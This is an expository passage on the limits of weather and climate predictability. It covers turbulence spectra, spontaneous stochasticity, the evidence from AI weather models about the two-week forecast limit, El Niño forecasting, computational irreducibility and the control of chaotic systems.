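Whether the horizon is finite depends on how a flow's energy is divided among its scales. The energy spectrum, E(k), describes this division, where the wavenumber k is larger for smaller eddies. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the turnover time is proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). The turbulence in Lilly's argument has p = 5/3, which gives the factor of 2^(−2/3) for each halving of size. A steeper spectrum leaves less energy in the small eddies, so they turn over more slowly. With p = 7/3, the factor is 2^(−1/3), and the sum rises to about 4.8 T₀.

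At p = 3 the turnover times stop shrinking, so every term of the series equals T₀ and the sum is infinite. Each halving of the smallest observed size extends the forecast by another T₀, so, as in ordinary chaos, there is no absolute limit on how far ahead one can predict.

Lorenz had extrapolated to the borderline case, p = 3, without running his model there. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) ran it in *Atmospheric predictability* and found that the turnover times still shrank by about 3% per halving. In a direct simulation of two-dimensional flow, they shrank by about 15%. Both results imply a finite horizon at p = 3, and Leung and colleagues could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz. For steeper spectra, they agree with him that the limit disappears.

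They also addressed a mathematical result that seems to contradict this limit. In two-dimensional flow with viscosity (the internal friction of a fluid), the error at any later time T is provably at most L(T) times the initial error, so a forecaster could reach any horizon by making the initial error small enough, whatever the spectrum. But when p is less than 3, L(T) grows exponentially as the model includes finer eddies. Confining the initial error to smaller eddies reduces it much more slowly, so the bound is useless in practice unless the forecaster resolves the scale at which viscosity smooths the flow. Weather models are too coarse for that by at least seven or eight orders of magnitude.

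### Viscosity and heat

Viscosity makes the limit slightly less than absolute, because friction damps out eddies below a certain size. For a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across, the formulas that Valadão and colleagues use give a smallest eddy of about 0.2 mm, which turns over in about three thousandths of a second. Errors too small to disturb even these eddies grow as in ordinary chaos, with a Lyapunov time of about the same length. A forecaster could in principle extend the forecast by reducing the initial error further, but each extra second would require an error about 10¹³⁷ times smaller.

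Even perfect knowledge of the air's starting state would not extend the forecast horizon, because the random thermal motion of molecules keeps disturbing the smallest eddies. Valadão and colleagues studied this effect by running pairs of shell-model simulations from exactly the same starting state but with different random noise. The noise first separated the two runs slightly. Ordinary chaos then amplified the difference until it reached the smallest eddies, and from there it spread to larger ones. In a strongly turbulent flow, the first two stages take almost no time, and the difference reaches the largest eddies after about one of their turnover times.

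Valadão and colleagues also followed a single disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies. Viscosity weakened it at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then it grew exponentially. When they included thermal noise, the disturbance weakened only until it was as small as the noise, and then the two runs separated as they would have from the noise alone. An act that small can change the later weather, but the motion of air molecules also changes it at every moment, and no forecaster could trace a particular storm to the act.

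### Spontaneous stochasticity

Since about 2000, physicists and mathematicians have found a deeper reason why the horizon stays finite. Consider two specks of dust in turbulent air. The speed at which they separate is roughly proportional to the cube root of the distance r between them. In suitable units,

dr/dt = r^(1/3).

If the specks start at the same point, one solution is r = 0, in which they stay together forever. Another is r = (2t/3)^(3/2), in which they separate at once. In other solutions, they stay together for any length of time and then separate. The equation and the starting point therefore do not determine what happens. The solution r = (2t/3)^(3/2) matches a law that the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found in 1926 from the paths of balloons, whose squared separation grew as the cube of time.

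In real air, viscosity smooths the motion at very small distances, and the equation without noise has a single solution. But a little noise is enough to separate the specks. As the noise and the viscosity both shrink toward zero, the spread of possible outcomes does not shrink with them, unless the noise shrinks far faster than the viscosity. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. It can affect a whole flow as well as the paths of specks within it, and researchers now identify the whole-flow version with the real butterfly effect.

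*Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) reviews the evidence for spontaneous stochasticity. Mathematicians have proved it for specks in the Kraichnan model, which replaces real turbulence with an artificial random flow, and for whole flows only in a few toy models. Computer simulations support it in shell models and in more realistic flows that start from a sharp boundary, such as two layers of fluid sliding past each other. No computer can yet simulate strongly turbulent flow in full detail together with the noise from heat, so simulations that include this noise use simplified equations. Experiments support it indirectly. Turbulence mixes a dye at a rate that barely depends on how fast the dye's molecules spread by themselves, and away from walls, spontaneous stochasticity is the only mechanism that can produce this. Laboratory attempts to watch particles separate in this way have been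 inconclusive because it is hard to follow enough particles for long enough.

Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, looked for the stages of error growth in measured turbulence. Nobody can restart a wind tunnel from almost the same state, so they searched a long record for moments that happened to be alike, as Lorenz had tried with weather maps. The record came from a probe that measured air speed at one point in a French wind tunnel 25,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds. In their main analysis, they described each moment by three successive readings, found the 50 closest matches in an earlier part of the record, and measured how the matches diverged.

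The differences grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time, and finally levelled off. Closer matches diverged faster in relative terms, and after a long enough delay the difference no longer depended on how close the match had been. The theory predicts this pattern, but it also predicts that the power does not depend on the quality of the match, and the measured power fell from 0.79 for the best matches to 0.42 for the worst. Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute this to rare, violent events, which have few close matches.

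A single probe is also a weak test of whether the flow is unpredictable. Three readings at one point give little information about the rest of the flow, so two moments with matching readings may come from quite different states. Wind also carries the eddies past the probe. Because air speeds differ more between points that are farther apart, even an unchanging pattern of eddies could produce a similar power law. The experiment agrees with the theory, but it does not show that better knowledge of the whole flow would fail to extend a forecast.

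### Where the two-week figure comes from

The theory predicts a finite horizon but does not give its length for the Earth's weather. The usual estimate is two weeks, often credited to Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it instead to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolating from this gave about two weeks. But a constant doubling time is a feature of ordinary chaos, so it cannot establish an absolute limit.

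Brisch and Kantz list other early estimates of 7 days from Philip Thompson in 1957, 10 days from G. D. Robinson in 1967 and about 14 days from Lorenz in 1969. Those three came from simplified equations of fluid flow, while more recent estimates come from detailed weather models. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts to a tenth would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

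Falko Judt and Tobias Selz used twin experiments, in which researchers run a model twice from almost identical states and treat one run as the real weather. The other run serves as a forecast made with a perfect model and nearly perfect data. The time until the two runs have nothing in common is an estimate of the intrinsic horizon. According to Vonich and Hakim, the differences between the runs levelled off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

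The meteorologist Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues object to using Lorenz's 1969 model to determine the number. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* (2022) points out that the model is linear, whereas the equations of the atmosphere are not. The model is also ill-conditioned, which means that a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the answer even without chaos. Its sensitivity may therefore come partly from how Lorenz set up the calculation. The model also leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive mid-latitude storms. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz later acknowledged that it lacked such processes.

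An older objection is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but gave the flow the 5/3 spectrum of three-dimensional turbulence. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this mismatch the main objection to the model. When they studied other kinds of flow, they found that the spectrum affected predictability much more than the choice of equation did. Their result supports Lorenz's general conclusion, but it also means that the length of the horizon in days depends on the atmosphere's actual spectrum.

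That spectrum is close to p = 3 for large weather systems and close to p = 5/3 for smaller motions, down to the scale at which viscosity dominates. The 5/3 part makes the horizon finite because it contains the smallest eddies. But Leung found in later work with simplified turbulence models that the p = 3 part considerably slows the fast growth of errors in the larger motions within the 5/3 range. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest errors were in the broadest features from the start. Forecasts like these may fail because of errors in large features before errors from tiny eddies have had time to spread to larger scales, and better observations of the large features would then extend them.

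Shen's objection therefore applies to the number of days more than to the idea of a limit. The finite horizon follows from the 5/3 spectrum at small scales, which research aircraft and airliners have measured, and from a theory of error growth, which simulations support. The estimates of 15 to 20 days come from weather models. If those models amplify small errors faster than the real atmosphere does, the true horizon is longer.

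## What AI weather models have shown about the two-week limit

Weather is a good test of whether AI can extend a prediction horizon, because meteorologists can check any forecast against measurements within days or weeks. Most AI weather models are neural networks that take in the state of the whole atmosphere and output its state 6 to 24 hours later. To look further ahead, forecasters feed the output back in. Developers train these networks on about 40 years of past weather instead of programming in the laws of physics. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction that the European Centre made by combining old observations with a physics-based model.

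### Gains inside the limit

AI has improved hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (*Nature*, August 2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model gained this extra day in predicting a storm's path, its strength and the extent of its winds. At the usual rate of progress, that gain would have taken about ten years. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. It can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so in 2026 its developers began generating 1,000 scenarios for each storm to estimate the odds of rare outcomes.

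This gain extends the practical horizon but does not test the intrinsic one, because three days is still far short of two weeks. It also shows how much room conventional forecasts had to improve. Meteorologists had expected good forecasts of a storm's strength to need very fine detail around its centre, yet this model works with data points 28 km apart. Google DeepMind calls the reason for its success an open question.

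Dong and Mengaldo (2026) note in *S2S-JEPA* that recent AI models excel at forecasting up to two weeks ahead, but their forecasts deteriorate after that. The challenge to the two-week limit comes from a different kind of experiment.

### Finding a better starting state afterwards

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, to ask how long a forecast could stay accurate if it began from the best possible starting state. To find that state, they used a method called gradient descent:

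1. Start GraphCast from ERA5's description of the atmosphere and forecast two days ahead.
2. Measure the forecast's error against ERA5's record of those two days.
3. Calculate how a slight change in each starting value would change the error, then adjust all the values a little in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat this up to 100 times, lengthen the forecast by three days, and continue from the improved starting state.

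They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, and lengthened the forecasts to 14 days. For 61 of the start times, they calculated with more digits and continued the forecasts to 32 days, when the processor ran out of memory. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data.

The adjusted starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In the longer runs, forecasts from these states were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts after five. Meteorologists commonly call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average is at least 0.6. By this standard, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern about 5 km up stayed useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim still detected some skill at 33 days.

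The method used the later weather to choose the starting state, so these runs did not predict anything. It is as if someone filmed a game of pinball and then searched for the starting position from which a simulation best reproduced the film. Finding one would show that the simulation can follow the ball's path, but it would not help anyone predict the next game. The 27.5 days of useful skill also fall within the 32 days of weather used to adjust the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim used only 14 days of weather, errors after day 14 grew about as fast as in an ordinary forecast.

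Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and acknowledge that nobody can yet find them in real time. Adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each date, which are of little use on other dates.

A forecaster would also have to find the right starting state extremely precisely. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of slightly different states, the differences doubled about once a day. Comparable AI models have useful skill for about nine days. If errors double daily, extending that to 27.5 days would require a starting error about 260,000 (2¹⁸) times smaller.

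### What the existence of such states proves

Vonich and Hakim argue that their result still counts against the two-week limit. If errors in small eddies ruined every large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state should let a model follow the real weather for a month. GraphCast should be especially likely to fail, because the version they used divides the globe into cells about 110 km wide and contains no small eddies.

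In *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025) suggest a different explanation for the result, that the adjusted runs may be "shadowing" the real weather. In some chaotic systems, a path repeatedly disturbed by small errors always has an undisturbed path close to it that starts from a slightly different point.

A simple example shows why shadowing matters here. Take a number between 0 and 1, treating 0 and 1 as the same point. At each step, double the number, drop any whole part and add a random kick of at most 0.001 in either direction. Someone who knows the starting number x₀ exactly, but not the kicks, loses track after about ten steps, because 2¹⁰ × 0.001 is about 1. Now suppose that someone records the kicks e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, and afterwards calculates a new starting number:

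y₀ = x₀ + e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + …

Doubling y₀ repeatedly, without kicks, gives a sequence that stays within 0.001 of the real one, although nobody could have predicted the real sequence beyond about ten steps. This starting number works because its later digits contain the effects of kicks that had not yet happened when the sequence began.

Something similar could be true of the weather. Small eddies might disturb the large-scale flow in ways that nobody can predict, and gradient descent might then build the effects of those disturbances into the starting state. The starting states contain only about 1.6% as many values as the month of weather they reproduce, but that doesn't rule this out, because in the example a single number with enough digits reproduces an endless sequence. The atmosphere is far more complicated, and nobody has shown that its motion meets the conditions for shadowing.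 Still, the example shows that a good starting state can exist for weather that was unpredictable in advance.

### The same states in a second model

Vonich and Hakim also gave their adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. The improvement was largest four days ahead, when the error fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some forecasts got worse. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather takes in the atmosphere at one moment, while GraphCast takes in two moments six hours apart. But the result also suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's flaws rather than making the description of the atmosphere more accurate.

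Some evidence suggests that part of the correction is real. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. The method also worked about as well in 12 cases that used a different reconstruction of past weather, so the result does not depend on GraphCast's training data.

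Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate the effect of correcting the starting state from the effect of correcting the model. They first left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights for each stretch of weather. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. The gain from adjusting the starting state therefore does not show that errors there were the main problem, because adjusting the weights can fit the same weather about equally well.

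They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%. The resulting starting states probably describe the atmosphere better, which would help reconstruct past weather. But Vonich and Hakim still used the later weather to find them.

### The missing butterfly effect

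In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether the AI model Pangu-Weather reproduces the real butterfly effect, in which errors grow faster as they get smaller. They compared it with ICON, a physics-based model, starting several runs of each from states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in current weather data. The differences grew extremely fast at first in ICON but barely grew in Pangu-Weather. After three days, the variance between Pangu-Weather's runs was about 100,000 times smaller than between ICON's. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

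When the starting differences were as large as today's uncertainty, the two models mostly agreed. Selz and Craig estimate that the real butterfly effect would dominate only after starting errors fell to 10–20% of their current size. An AI model can therefore forecast well today without reproducing that effect.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six AI models, using ten sizes of starting difference and 45-day runs. In ICON, reducing the differences eventually stopped extending the forecast, which implied a limit of 12 to 13 days for the chosen accuracy. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit. GraphCast showed one at about 15 days, but the fast early growth of its differences came from numerical noise spread evenly over the globe, whereas in ICON the growth began where rain was falling, as meteorologists expect.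 In two other models, the fast early growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

The design of the network made little difference, so Selz and Craig think the training data is the cause. Even the best descriptions of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their experiment. The data therefore never contain two accurately measured states that are almost identical, and a network trained on them cannot learn how quickly such states diverge. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, found a related effect when they ran eight models for a simulated year. The stable models removed small-scale noise the team had added to their inputs.

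Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question. This is reasonable because ICON's errors grow through known physical processes. But their experiments compare one kind of model with another, all from a single start date in June 2021. They do not measure how fast tiny differences grow in the real atmosphere.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales, as they should, but the team found that the models did poorly at reproducing the fast early growth at small scales. The evidence for this comes mainly from NeuralGCM-ENS. At scales of about 400 km, the variance among its forecasts started at less than a tenth of that in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble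 and stayed lower. In the other three models, the differences at that scale were already about as large as they could get, so no early growth could be seen. The team also used only one start date, the same one as Selz and Craig, and ran the forecasts for five days.

### Models that predict the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, linked the missing butterfly effect to another oddity, the networks' ability to predict past weather. They trained a network on ERA5 to take in one day's weather and output the previous day's. By the 0.6 standard, it had useful skill 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the same kind of network trained in the normal direction.

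Predicting the weather backwards should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the air, much as stirring spreads milk through coffee until nobody can tell where it was poured in. When a computer runs the equations backwards, tiny errors grow so fast that the calculation soon breaks down.

To find out why the networks could do it, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a standard test system whose equations are fully known. Their version has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. A network that received only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, behaved like an AI weather model. It predicted well both forward and backward in time and had no butterfly effect. When a network received all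 the variables at every step, its forecast errors were about seven times larger, its backward predictions failed, and tiny differences grew rapidly, as they do in the system itself.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute all of this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without simulating them, so errors in those motions never spread through its forecast. This may also help explain why Google DeepMind's hurricane model does so well with data points 28 km apart, although Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not test it.

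Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the shorter steps only to fill the gaps between longer ones. When the team ran the one-hour version continuously, small differences grew quickly and spread to larger scales, as in a physics-based model. Its forecasts had useful skill for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

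They do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect. Even hourly ERA5 data leave out most small-scale motion, and the one-hour version produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible. Some of the lost skill may also come from running the one-hour version 24 times to forecast a day, since each run can add a new error. The Lorenz 96 experiment is better evidence because the team could remove the fast variables without changing the time step and compare each network with the true equations.

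### Two readings, and what would decide between them

Vonich and Hakim suspect that the two-week limit is too short for large-scale weather. They think small eddies may affect large weather systems only weakly, so how far ahead forecasters can predict would depend mostly on how well they know the large systems. An AI model that leaves out the eddies would then lose little accuracy. The winter-storm forecasts that Durran and Gingrich studied fit this view, because their largest errors were in the broadest features. Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, their result applies only to large weather patterns and would not let anyone predict a particular thunderstorm a month ahead.

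The other reading is that AI models do not reproduce the process that sets the limit, so their behaviour cannot show that the limit is wrong. The Lorenz 96 experiment supports this reading. Small errors grow fast in that system, but networks trained on coarse-grained data from it showed no such growth. The slow growth of tiny errors in AI weather models is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere. The month-long runs are also weak evidence, because shadowing could produce them even if the limit is real. The second reading is better supported, but the exact length of the limit remains uncertain because the usual estimates come from physics-based models, which have flaws of their own.

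A real-time forecast could provide much stronger evidence. It would have to start only from observations made before the forecast began and predict day-to-day large-scale weather better than climatology three or four weeks ahead, on many dates and in every season. Barely passing two weeks would not be enough, because the probabilistic forecasts that Buizza and Leutbecher studied already did so. Predicting slow changes would not be enough either. Dong and Mengaldo's model forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather, and at five to six weeks it beats the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on several measures.

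Repeated success would refute a two-week limit for large-scale weather. Failure would be harder to interpret, because forecasters might have missed a good starting state.

Forecasters could also get evidence about what sets the horizon by measuring how much each improvement in the starting data extends their forecasts. If the large weather systems set it, each halving of the starting error should keep adding about the same amount of time, but if the real butterfly effect does, the gains should shrink once errors fall below about a tenth of their present size. Until then, the two explanations predict nearly the same gains. Errors double about once a day, so a tenfold reduction would add only about 3.3 days to a forecast.

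## What can still be predicted or controlled past the horizon

Past the forecast horizon, wherever it lies, nobody can predict the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Mumbai on a given afternoon three years from now, but people there know that July will be wetter than January.

### Attractors and stable statistics

From almost any starting state, Lorenz's 1963 equations soon settle into the same limited set of states, called the attractor. It has two lobes, as *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates, and the system circles in one for a while before crossing to the other. Two runs that start almost together soon end up in different places on the attractor, but neither leaves it, and in the long run both spend the same share of their time in each part.

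Lorenz's doubling rule for numbers between 0 and 1 shows why. Take a large group of starting numbers spread evenly over an interval 0.001 wide. Each step stretches the group to twice its width, and whenever the group straddles one half, the rule folds it back over itself. After 17 steps the total stretching is about 131,000-fold, so the group lies folded about 131 times across the whole range and covers it almost evenly. A group that started anywhere else would end up the same way. The stretching that ruins the forecast of any single number therefore also gives nearly all starting numbers the same long-run statistics. (There are exceptions. Starting from 0.1, the rule soon alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever.)

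Averaging over many parts can also produce stable quantities. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, give the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the pressure can be calculated from the volume, temperature and amount of gas with a law taught in school.

### Two kinds of predictability

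In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) defined climate as the statistics of the weather over a long but finite period, and distinguished two ways of predicting it. Predictions of the first kind start from the present state and describe how the statistics will change over time, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind describe how the statistics would differ if outside conditions changed. His example was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Predictions of the second kind don't depend on the order in which particular days of weather occur, so they aren't ruined by the growth of small errors that limits weather forecasts.

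A prediction of the second kind is conditional. It can describe how the climate would change if carbon dioxide doubled but, as Lorenz pointed out, not whether it will double. Responsibility requires this type of forecast. A government deciding whether to build coal plants needs to know how the climate would differ with and without them, and it can learn a lot about that without knowing the weather on any future date.

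The two kinds of prediction can interfere with each other. If something in the present state makes the next decade predictably unusual, that decade is a poor sample of the long-run statistics. Researchers who want to measure the effect of carbon dioxide then have to simulate a much longer period.

### El Niño and the ocean's memory

The sea surface usually changes more slowly than the air above it. Lorenz reasoned that if each pattern of sea temperatures brings its own mix of weather, forecasters can predict the mix for as long as they can predict the sea temperatures. The best-known case is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years and shifts rainfall over much of the world. It is the warm phase of a cycle called the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). Scientists measure the cycle by how far the surface temperature in a central region, Niño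 3.4, departs from normal, and they usually require at least 0.5°C of warming for five months to declare an El Niño. Warm water builds up below the surface beforehand, which gives forecasters early warning.

El Niño forecasts lose skill quickly when they extend through the northern spring, a problem known as the spring barrier. Ludescher, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* that this usually limits the reliable warning time of official forecasts to about six months. *Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction to Mesoscale Ocean Currents* (2026) used an AI model of the ocean to look for the errors that damage forecasts most. Small errors in ocean currents altered the eddies, which produced large-scale temperature errors that grew fastest around the time of the spring barrier.

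In tests on past events, several methods predict El Niño much further ahead. Researchers commonly consider a forecast useful if the correlation between predicted and actual temperature departures is above 0.5. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) reports that a type of neural network stayed above this level for up to 20 months, or 11 to 18 months when the researchers withheld 24 years of data at a time for testing. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports 26 months for 1980–2021, with weaker results after 2000. But *Precursors, Pathways, and State-Dependent Reliability of Long-range ENSO Prediction* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physics-based climate model started in August also had useful skill for December of the following year, 16 months ahead.

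AI has no clear lead here. *LatENSO v1.0* (Panahi and Bracco, 2026) compares the average correlations of several methods, fitted to the same data, at lead times of 1 to 18 months. A neural network scored 0.667 and a small set of equations based on ocean physics scored 0.685. A hybrid of the two, using data from the tropical Pacific alone, scored 0.673, statistically no different from either. These different methods may have similar scores because they are all near a limit set by the data or by the ocean itself. Mao and colleagues mention a limit set by the ocean as a possible reason why the skill of physics-based forecasts seems to have levelled off.

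The El Niño of 2026 was a harder test because nobody knew the outcome in advance. At the start of the year, Ludescher and colleagues had two statistical methods that gave conflicting forecasts. One had been right in 13 of 14 real-time forecasts and gave a 91.4% chance of no El Niño. The other gave a 71.4% chance of a weak one, about 0.84°C. The methods had conflicted in this way six times before, and an El Niño had followed twice. The team used Laplace's rule of succession to combine the two forecasts into a probability of an El Niño of (2 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 37.5%.

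The US government's forecasters were closer. In April, the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave a 61% chance that El Niño would emerge by May–July and a one-in-four chance that it would become very strong, meaning at least 2°C above normal. *April 2026 El Niño Predictions* (2026), from the US government laboratory GFDL, compared many runs of a model from slightly different starting states. The runs varied too much to predict El Niño's strength precisely, but they indicated that a moderate or strong one by autumn was unusually likely. In mid-May, the Climate Prediction Center put the chance of El Niño conditions the following winter at 96%. By its November update, Niño 3.4 was 2.5°C warmer than normal, about three times the strength that Ludescher's team had predicted. The *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* from WMO, the United Nations weather agency,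 gives an 80% chance that El Niño will last into March–May 2027.

One event is not enough to judge a probabilistic forecast. Still, the official forecasters became confident only in May, which fits the six-month figure better than the 16 months or more that the best methods achieve on past data.

### Systems with no shortcut

Some systems may be hard to predict even with perfect data, because no calculation can find their future state faster than they reach it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls them computationally irreducible. To learn the state of such a system after a million steps, one has to work through all million steps. Wolfram proposed that these systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists struggle to model complex phenomena.

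In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld examined how much this rules out. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. For each rule, they tried to coarse-grain the automaton by replacing each block of cells with a single symbol and finding a new rule for the symbols. Running the original automaton and then summarising it had to give exactly the same result as summarising it first and then running the new rule.

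They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells becomes a 1 when all three are 1s and a 0 otherwise, the blocks follow the very simple rule 128. This works because under rule 146 a solid run of three or more 1s loses one cell at each end per step, and no new run of that length can form. So we can predict that a run of 1,001 ones will shrink to a single cell after 500 steps, without knowing the cells around it.

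Some large-scale features of an irreducible system can be predicted, but they may not be the features people care about. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. They found a predictable summary of it, but the summary tracks only the pattern 01010, which never appears after the starting row. Rule 146 has a more informative summary, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain sixteen rules, including rule 30, perhaps only because they lacked computing power. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost all cellular automata can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale.

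### Where the statistics fail too

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but they name two kinds of system in which even the statistics may be unpredictable. Some systems have several attractors, so their long-run behaviour depends on where they start. In others, the statistics change unpredictably over time.

The Earth's climate may belong to the first group, or nearly so. Lorenz described a conjecture that it has a glacial and an interglacial state, and that it stays in each for a long time before changing fairly quickly to the other. Predicting which state a system will reach can be very hard. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) finds that when a fast chaotic system disturbs a slow one with two stable states, the boundary between the starting points that lead to each state can become extremely intricate. The share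 of starting points whose outcome is uncertain then shrinks only as ε^α, where ε is the measurement error. With a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. If α is 0.1, halving that share requires an error about a thousand times smaller, and if α is 0, better measurement does not reduce it.

Sometimes a forecaster cannot even work out the odds. In *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin*, Lucente, Herbert and Bouchet (2021) studied a simplified model of El Niño with random noise and two attractors, only one of which has strong El Niños. For each starting state, they calculated the probability of a strong El Niño within a set time. For some states it was practically 0 or 1, and for others it lay in between but changed gradually between neighbouring states, so a rough measurement of the starting state was enough to estimate it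 well. In the remaining region, it changed so sharply that a forecaster could not determine it in practice.

Forecasters usually estimate a system's statistics from past records, so if those statistics drift, the estimates describe how the system used to behave. AI Impacts suggests that this could happen in the brain, where the range of likely behaviour may itself change chaotically.

At a tipping point, the change is abrupt. Sornette and Osorio give an equation for the level of activity S at one point in a system, such as a network of neurons:

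dS/dt = χ(μS + 2βS³ − S⁵).

Here μ represents the conditions at that point, χ sets the speed of change, and β is a positive constant. With β = 1, a system at rest (S = 0) returns to rest after a small disturbance as long as μ is below zero. Once μ rises above zero, any disturbance grows and S jumps to about 1.4. Lowering μ slightly does not undo the jump, because S stays high until μ falls below −1. Records of the system at rest would not show how it behaves after the jump, but they might contain a warning, because small disturbances die away at the rate χ|μ| and so last longer as μ approaches zero.

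Rare, very large events can make a system's statistics hard to learn even when those statistics don't change. Suppose that the smallest event causes one unit of damage and that events ten times larger are only ten times rarer. In the long run, events that cause between 1,000 and 10,000 units do as much total damage as those that cause between 1 and 10. But a record of 100 events has only about a 10% chance of including one above 1,000, so most such records make the system look much safer than it is.

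Sornette and Osorio argue that many of these extreme events are "dragon-kings", which arise from a different mechanism than smaller events, such as a temporary runaway feedback, and may therefore give some warning. They apply this idea to earthquakes, financial crashes and epileptic seizures. On another view, these extreme events are "black swans", which begin like any small event and happen to keep growing, so nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

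### Steering a chaotic system

Controlling a system is different from predicting it. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's motto, "All unstable processes, we shall control." In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke found a way to control chaotic systems with very small nudges. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that the system would repeat forever if it stayed exactly on one. The system keeps passing close to each of them and drifting away. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that the controller identifies some of the shorter cycles, chooses one, and keeps the system on it by making small, well-timed changes to an adjustable setting.

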